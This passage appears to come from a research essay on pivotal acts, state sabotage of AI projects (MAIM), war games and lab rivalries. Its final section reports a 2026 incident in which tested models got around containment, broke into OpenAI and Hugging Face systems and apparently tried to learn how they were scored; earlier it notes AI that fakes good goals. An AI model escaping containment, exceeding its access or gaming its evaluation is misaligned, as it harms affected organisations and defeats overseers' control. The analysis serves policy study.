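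Finally, no attacker has had a tool that worked everywhere at once. Iraq rebuilt in secret because Israel had destroyed one reactor and left the scientists, the money and the rest of the country alone. A tool that found and disabled every AI chip in the world might prevent that kind of recovery, at least for a while, but it would also hit nuclear-armed states, all on the same day.

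## Expert assessments of sabotage and preventive attack between states

A government could also attempt a pivotal act, and it would have an army to protect it and more money than a company. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call one version of this the "US National Project", in which the American government takes control of AI development at home, tries to hold other countries back, and races to build AI far smarter than human experts. It then uses its military advantage to control AI development everywhere else. They based the scenario on earlier writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They think the government is likely to try something like it.

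### The risks of a national project

Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, but they consider the project unacceptably dangerous. They list seven ways it could fail:

- The United States could lose its lead.
- Dangerous AI could spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- Rivals could sabotage the project or go to war over it.
- Progress could stall for lack of chips or ideas.
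- The project could lose control of its own AI.
- Superintelligence might not bring a decisive advantage, for example because it could not prevent nuclear retaliation.
- The people in charge could seize power, or the government could refuse to take the steps needed to secure the world.

Some of these failures would do little harm in themselves. For example, a project that ran out of chips would just stop. But the project has to avoid all seven to achieve its aim. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and the chances were independent, its chance of success would be about 48%. The 90% is invented, but the calculation shows how a plan with no obviously fatal weakness can still be more likely to fail than to work.

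Barnett and Scher worry most about losing control. The project would probably use AI systems as researchers to design better AI systems, and it would do so in a hurry. An advanced system with the wrong goals could pretend convincingly to have the right ones, so the developers might not know that they had built something dangerous. They compare the project with three other paths: today's light regulation, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and an international "off switch" followed by a halt. Their ratings of the risks are:

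| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers whose institute advocates a halt, and someone more confident about alignment would rate the first column differently. The project is rated well on misuse because a single controller can keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which is also part of the appeal of a pivotal act. Barnett and Scher add that if the government decided its own project was too dangerous, it would have fewer developers to stop and could put them to work on technology for enforcing a halt.

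### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A national project might never gain control over anyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage it first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They were responding to a proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, made by a commission that advises the US Congress. They picture the programme as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily watch and whose staff would have to include many Chinese researchers.

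China would have two reasons to attack such a compound. The Americans could use a superintelligence to dominate China, or they could lose control of it and endanger everyone. American leaders might accept the risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would not allow the first atomic test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of more than one in ten.

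They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each great power can sabotage the others' AI projects and knows that its own bid for dominance would provoke them to do so.

The sabotage would begin covertly, with spies reading a developer's messages to work out what to target. Hackers or insiders might then steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), tamper with its training data, or make the developer's chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might blame a disappointing result on bad luck. If this did not work, the attackers could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, then bomb the data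 centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They estimate that building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that great powers are already in a standoff in which each could sabotage the others' superintelligence projects, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They say each government should tell the others which projects it would attack and how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that both would remain open to retaliation. Data centres should be far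 from cities, in case somebody bombs them. Inspectors could help governments distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, and AI systems might eventually do the inspecting without revealing a site's secrets. Governments would also have to keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might ignore the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to last only until states have better ways to verify what others are doing.

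MAIM resembles a pivotal act in that one actor attacks another's AI projects without its consent. The main difference is that the attacker announces the threat beforehand. A particular act of sabotage might still surprise the victim, who might never trace it, but the victim would have known what was likely to provoke it and could have held back. The company in the chip example gives its rivals no such choice. MAIM also relies mostly on methods that states already have, so no one has to trust a superhuman AI system to carry it out. Its purpose is to stop anyone from dominating the rest, which includes deterring a company from preparing to burn all its rivals' GPUs.

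Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in the Perry World House collection that he can imagine a coalition of states threatening military action, in extreme cases, against a country that has broken clear safety standards. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike, which becomes more likely without such standards.

### Objections to MAIM

Deterrence by sabotage depends on governments knowing how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that they often will not know. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had needed far less computing power than American models of similar quality, and the release appears to have surprised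 American officials.

States could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, and attack. Or American spies might miss a new design that gave China an insurmountable lead. Both countries would also have many laboratories to watch, with at least a dozen in the United States alone. More spying would help, but spies who learn how advanced a rival's AI is can also steal it. A state that steals a model may feel less need to attack because it has caught up, but two states would then have a dangerous system.

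Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on almost every count. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a government can tolerate each one and never object. MAIM's defenders propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year.

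This is a clearer line than "AGI", but a developer could still approach it gradually. If AI systems did 60% of a laboratory's research one year, 80% the next and 95% the year after, a rival would have to decide what share crossed the line and find out whether the laboratory had reached it.

Sabotage might not stop a project for long. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Barnett and Scher add that each attack may teach the victim to fix the weakness that made it possible, until the attackers run out of methods. They also note that laboratories need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but weak enough to let foreign governments spy on the laboratories and sabotage them.

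A government might also be too frightened of retaliation to carry out its threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders could prefer some risk of American domination later to a risk of nuclear war now. They describe another strategy, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its data centres and hides its progress. They admit this is risky but do not find it obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. If several states adopted it, each would know less about its rivals and have more reason to fear them.

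Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, argued that even if sabotage always worked, a state would have little reason to give up its superintelligence project in advance, because it would lose the same project either way. As an invented example, suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and thinks there is a 20% chance that its rivals will fail to stop it. If sabotage takes away only the project, continuing is worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing. To make stopping the better choice, the rivals would have to impose an additional loss of more than 25 whenever they succeeded. They could do that by destroying more valuable targets, but this would also make retaliation more likely.

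A stable standoff would still leave much of the danger in place. Barnett and Scher think that even if the United States and China could promise never to use AI to dominate each other, they might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

### Whether MAIM creates the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these objections apply to the race for superintelligence itself. They argue that even without MAIM, states would misjudge each other's progress, panic over sudden breakthroughs and consider attacking. A US promise to use superintelligence peacefully, for example, would not reassure Russia. On this view, rejecting MAIM would not bring peace, but governments can choose whether to discuss their red lines and arrange inspections before the pressure to attack becomes severe.

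They also say that critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, so the victim has to survive the attack and know who launched it. Sabotage happens before a rival has used its superintelligence, so it can work even if nobody finds out who was responsible. They don't think red lines have to be exact, either. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and no rival has seemed interested in testing that threshold. They cite projections in which AI systems that had taken over AI research would need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

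Hendrycks and Khoja answer the complaint that an attacked state might as well continue by arguing that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose slower and safer methods if its rivals threatened to attack only the most dangerous ones. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

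Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. A government that expects a rival to gain complete military superiority could consider bombing the rival's data centres without any theory of deterrence. But this does not establish that MAIM would make war less likely. Clearer red lines should prevent some attacks made by mistake, but Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand superintelligence better, and governments that regard sabotage as normal will probably do more of it. Neither they nor their critics estimate which effect would be larger.

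Later events have weakened their comparison of MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which had included the strikes of June 2025. Since they wrote, the same countries have fought a second war and inspectors have lost access to most of Iran's nuclear sites. MAIM is supposed to lead to more inspections over time, but in Iran the attacks led to fewer. Iran is much weaker than the United States, though, and two powers able to sabotage each other might both see more benefit in inspections.

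Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence is the coercive act, that rivals could consider such an attempt an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. If governments came to agree with Hendrycks and Khoja, a company planning a pivotal act could expect foreign states to treat it as an enemy before it had attacked anyone.

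### Whether a great power would attack

States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) ask whether states would do so over AI, and they think an AI race could make war more likely in several ways. Armies would automate more of their decisions and leave people less time to think in a crisis, perhaps even about launching nuclear weapons. Governments would find it hard to tell who was stronger, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons, and both sides might expect to win.

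But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would deliberately start a war to stop the other's AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and many leaders probably regard it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country taking that risk over activity that looked harmless. In support, they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack, and Wildeford and Delaney's article.

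Hendrycks and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than wait to be dominated. Part of the disagreement is about how well leaders will understand what is happening. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that intelligence agencies already see the danger and would routinely prepare attacks on rival data centres. They are probably right about the preparations, since such agencies exist to spy on rivals and find weaknesses in their computers. But a president would want much better evidence before approving a missile strike on another nuclear power.

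Evidence about a rival's AI progress could improve suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a government could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. American leaders accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and they might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An AI race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there would threaten both sides' AI projects as well as the island.

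This creates a difficulty for people who want governments to take superintelligence seriously. Leaders who dismiss the idea have no reason to regulate superintelligence or start a war over it. Convincing them that it could be decisive gives them a reason to seek an agreement, but also a reason to attack. Which they choose may depend on whether an agreement is available by then.

For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues object to describing the United States and China as locked in a race for superintelligence. They see little public sign that China is trying to build it first, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. They suggest sharing alignment research instead, even with rivals, since no country benefits when another loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the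 unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

These researchers have no record of great powers attacking each other's AI projects, so they reason from nuclear history and their sense of how leaders behave. They reach different conclusions partly because they assume different amounts of warning.

### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that superintelligence probably would not leave other states defenceless, because a state with nuclear weapons could still destroy some of its attacker's cities. The fear of being left defenceless is what would motivate a preventive attack. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous even for the United States. A country that AI had made enormously rich and powerful would face the same danger from any nuclear-armed opponent.

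To escape it, the country would have to destroy all the opponent's nuclear weapons at once or intercept every one that survived. Destroying them all would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles, and hitting them at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If an opponent had 200 separate weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy all of them only about 13% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, at least one would survive in about 18% of attempts. These numbers are illustrative, and Fearon argues that the attacker could not know the real ones with any confidence.

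The opponent could also make the task harder by building decoys, keeping submarines in large lakes where enemy ships cannot follow, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker built a perfect missile shield, the opponent could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Most of these countermeasures do not require advanced AI.

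The independence assumption matters because an AI system that found a flaw in the software controlling all 200 weapons might disable them together. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. His argument is also weaker against AI that could manipulate people on a large scale. He concedes that he does not know what a state could do if its rival's AI could brainwash or blackmail its leaders.

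Fearon criticizes arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything physics doesn't forbid. If we accept that premise, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI immediately, everywhere, and by force if necessary. He sees this as a reason not to start from that premise. Yudkowsky starts from a premise close to that one and reaches a similar conclusion about the need to stop everyone.

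Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Before modern medicine, people could not have conceived of viruses, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Rendall and colleagues also compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. These comparisons are a fair warning against confidence, but they are no reason to think any particular defence would fail. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten humanity, so his argument does not address the risk of losing control of AI.

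Fearon's argument makes it harder to choose between a tool that destroys only rivals' AI chips and one that also disables their nuclear weapons. The first would leave the state that used it open to nuclear retaliation from several governments at once, and he thinks the second is unlikely to work reliably.

### Rivals who expect a surprise act

If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to attack an AI project before it succeeds, because they could still defend themselves afterwards, but they may not believe him. According to the editors of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues in his chapter that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A leader who believed that a rival could soon disarm the country might strike first, even if that belief was wrong. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side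 fears that the other is about to attack.

A plan for a surprise pivotal act would add to this fear. Suppose a government suspects that a foreign company is building a tool to disable its AI chips, and perhaps its missiles as well. The government would lose 100 units of value if the company used the tool. It would lose 20 units by attacking the company, with an 80% chance of preventing the larger loss, so it should attack if it thinks the company is more than 25% likely to use the tool. If it waits until the company has moved its work underground, and an attack's chance of success falls to 40%, that threshold rises to 50%. Waiting might give the government better evidence, but because it would also make an attack less likely to succeed, the government has reason to attack early, even though its suspicion may be wrong.

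Mueller lists three ways to discourage such an attack. A developer can make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the other side and offer it some benefit for leaving the project alone. All three are difficult for a company with a secret plan. Hiding and fortifying its data centres makes it look more suspicious. It can threaten retaliation only by revealing its capabilities. A promise not to use the tool would be false, and inspectors who looked closely enough to verify it might discover the plan.

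The government most likely to strike might be one far behind in AI rather than the closest competitor. A country only a few months behind can hope to catch up or steal the leader's model. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so a company far ahead of every other AI developer could still be in danger from a government that was hardly competing.

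## War games and surveys

Nobody has seen a government react to the sudden loss of its AI chips, but researchers have run war games about similar crises. Officials and analysts play the roles of leaders, receive news of a crisis and decide what to do, while the organisers record their reasoning. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the closest of these games to a surprise pivotal act, because an American government faces an AI-driven attack and the players are not told who is behind it.

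### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. Between 11 and 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The two-hour game was set in a near future much like the present.

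In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. In the second half, set a week later, the government has confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to do.

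In the first half, all four groups discussed who was responsible, because the answer determined what they would recommend. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that they would want a response strong enough to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted alone, they would want to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread. The players could not prepare for every possibility, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

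Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Players suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

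Once they learned that AI agents were to blame, all four groups wanted to attack the agents and thought cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, but they were unsure how to do either. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which resemble the emergency devices Critch had proposed. They also wished the United States had already set up a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks governments would need for a joint response.

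The exercise gives some support to mesaoptimizer's prediction that a surprise act would lead to conflict. The company in the chip example would put every major government in the same position as the players in the first half of the exercise. Officials would probably suspect their main rival, and Chinese officials would have good reason to if the company was American.

The players' later interest in working with China is less reassuring than it might seem. They wanted to cooperate because they had learned that no country was behind the attack, but someone would be responsible for a pivotal act. If China traced the attack to an American company, it would have little reason to see the company as a threat to both governments, though it might if American chips had failed too. A tool that destroyed every chip in the world might therefore cause less hostility between states than one that spared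 its owner's allies.

The players also learned the truth within a week, and they could believe it because it came from the organisers. A real government might wait much longer, or dismiss the explanation as a rival's cover story. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, a series of seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026, the players got no such clear answer. In the scenario, China ran a disinformation campaign that exploited American anger about AI, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response in time for it to help.

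Robot Insurgency also suggests that a shock might leave a government divided over whether to halt AI development, even if everyone blamed AI for it. In every run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for cyberdefence. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they thought the American government had little ability to do so and would depend on the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad.

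Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official and 11 analysts and the fourth had only officials, yet all four groups agreed on several points, which is somewhat reassuring. But four groups is a small sample. If only half of all such groups would choose to attack the AI agents, four groups in a row would still do so about 6% of the time. Smith and colleagues also report themes rather than votes, so it is unclear how many players would have supported force against China before they knew who was responsible. And nobody played China's leaders, whose reaction to an American mobilisation would help decide whether the crisis became a war.

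RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 later games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The games cover five different crises, including one about energy on the Korean Peninsula, so they are better for finding recurring problems than for measuring how often a government would choose force in a particular crisis.

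### Players who think AGI is decisive

How far a government would go to stop a rival may depend on what its leaders think AGI would do for whoever builds it first. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first builder a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

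An aggressive response need not be an attack, but the need to bypass procedures matters because those procedures let officials who doubt a plan object or ask what a rival will do next. If leaders who believe in a decisive advantage are also the most willing to skip them, the governments most tempted by a pivotal act would be the least likely to examine it properly. mesaoptimizer expected an actor to leave out other countries because they would refuse. The exercise suggests that it might also leave out much of its own government to save time.

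RAND has since built a game, Breakwater, specifically about attacks on a rival's AI. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry to protect a lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. The attack could be military, a cyberattack, or another act that states normally avoid in peacetime. The game's designers want to learn when competitors would resort to such attacks, what makes the competition more or less stable over time, and how beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress affect the risks that players will take.

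Rendall and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether a great power would attack, and the question about beliefs is central to that disagreement. Researchers could test how much beliefs matter by giving several groups the same crisis and telling some that AGI is one year away and others that it is twenty years away. So far, RAND has drawn only initial observations and hypotheses from the early plays of Breakwater, and later games would have to test them.

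War games may also attract players who take AGI more seriously than most leaders do. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues looked for officials in offices that worked on AI policy and others who had shown an interest in the subject. Such players may be good judges of what a well-informed government would do, but they are less useful for predicting how a president who has never thought about superintelligence would react to news of a rival's breakthrough.

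### Intelligence Rising

The Robot Insurgency players all belonged to one government and could not attack each other. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players represent competing governments and AI companies, and their choices affect how quickly AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years.

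The companies usually ended up in a race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players running the companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the front-runner from deploying AI that would transform the world. The games produced both the race that Critch fears and the preventive attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues predict, although the players were not following a plan for a pivotal act.

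Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that espionage and cyberattacks were widespread and that players found it hard to cooperate. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but destabilised relations between the players. This was the closest any action in the games came to burning all GPUs, and it had both the benefit that supporters of a pivotal act hope for and the cost that critics expect. The games cannot show which was larger, because the wars and delays are simulated, so nobody dies and researchers gain no time to solve the alignment problem.

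Companies' actions did not match what they told governments, which is a separate problem for a pivotal act. A company that asked a government to trust its chip-destroying tool would be asking it to rely on the company's own account of the tool's safety.

A game's format can make its players more warlike than real leaders. Players know the game will end within hours or days, so they have little reason to fear later retaliation. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, the threat of such retaliation sustained cooperation. Players may also attack out of curiosity. But they do not feel the fear that real officials would feel after losing their data centres, so it is hard to say whether games exaggerate the danger overall.

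### Testing what causes escalation

These games are mostly exploratory. They can reveal options that nobody had considered, but they do not isolate what made a group choose force. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* contrasts them with analytic war games, which researchers design like scientific experiments, controlling what differs between groups and running the game often enough to tell a real effect from chance.

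Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came close to this standard with a war game that put 580 players in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of that vulnerability did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because teams that trusted their cyber weapon were more inclined to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability had a less direct effect by encouraging teams to automate decisions about nuclear weapons or hand them to lower-ranking commanders.

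This is some evidence against the idea that a government would launch its missiles as soon as it feared losing them. It also suggests that part of the danger comes from the side with the new tool, which might trust it too much. However, the test was milder than a pivotal act would be, because a team that knows its systems have a weakness is in a less frightening position than a government whose data centres have all just been destroyed.

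### What a survey would have to ask

A survey can reach many more people than a war game, but its results depend heavily on the wording. A person could want governments to stop superintelligence development and still oppose bombing data centres in a country that refused to stop, so support for a halt or an international treaty is not evidence of support for a pivotal act. A useful question about force would have to specify who attacks, whether the target gets a warning, whether other countries have agreed, and whether the target has nuclear weapons. Otherwise, two people who gave the same answer might have pictured very different attacks. In Robot Insurgency, the identity of the attacker changed nearly everything the players recommended.

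Researchers can measure how much a detail matters by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a sample. Suppose 1,000 people read that the target has nuclear weapons and another 1,000 read that it does not. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference in support of more than about 4.5 percentage points. But respondents would still be answering in a few seconds, without facing any consequences, about an event that may never happen.

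Expert surveys have a different weakness, because few people are experts in both AI and nuclear strategy. An AI researcher may be able to judge whether a company could control the system that designed its chip-destroying tool, but has no special knowledge of how Chinese or Russian leaders would respond to an attack. Specialists in nuclear strategy have the opposite problem. Whether a pivotal act would raise total risk depends on both judgements, so a survey of either group alone could not settle the question.

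## How labs and governments have reacted to feared and actual AI intrusions

Unlike players in a war game, AI companies and governments have had to live with their choices in two situations that resemble parts of a pivotal act. In 2015, the founders of OpenAI feared that a rival laboratory would use AI to dominate the world, and their emails show how they responded. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of outside organisations, and the victims had to decide how to treat the companies responsible.

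### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

Critch expects developers to race when they fear what a rival would do with AGI. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI or published by OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use was not obvious.

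Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also thought it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

OpenAI's founders responded much as Critch would predict. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The day after OpenAI launched, it raised its first employees' salaries by $100,000 because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make them large counteroffers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote in January 2016 that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000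 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

The founders' fear of what DeepMind might do if it won was enough to make them compete, though nothing in these emails shows that DeepMind was planning a pivotal act. This supports Critch, but it also supports the commenter who thought developers already had plenty of reasons to race.

Musk's co-founders at OpenAI began to fear his power in 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company with him. He wanted more than half the shares and initial control, though he said his influence would soon fall to about 25% of a larger board. On 20 September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head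 of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. The founders kept the nonprofit for the time being. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this as the power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

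The same fear that made the founders race against DeepMind also made two of them risk losing their main funder to keep Musk from controlling AGI. But this did not slow them down. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. By March, Altman was working on a way for large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment.

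The emails also show distrust inside the team, which Critch expects in an institution that plans to act against the rest of the world. Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and two days later Altman admitted he had lost a lot of trust in them. But besides the fate of humanity, they were arguing about shares and job titles, as people at many new companies do.

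The emails became public through a bitter lawsuit, so they are probably not a fair sample of what the founders said to each other. The two sides also disagree about motives. Musk's court filing cites Brockman's diary for November 2017 as evidence that Musk's co-founders secretly had other plans. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of using OpenAI to benefit his own businesses. Ambition and money could explain some of the racing. The emails also can't show how much faster AI advanced because OpenAI existed.

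### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face's. An independent assessment by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring their performance. They also reached accounts on four other services.

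The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced its part in it on 21 July. For most of the time between those dates, OpenAI did not know it was the attacker. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cut off the access its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the start of the behaviour to May.

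Hugging Face's staff reacted with surprise and some curiosity. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report on the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In its first announcement, OpenAI presented the response as a partnership between the two companies. There is no public sign that Hugging Face retaliated.

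American officials were much more hostile. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)), and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it "reckless" for OpenAI to continue the tests after seeing agents misbehave.

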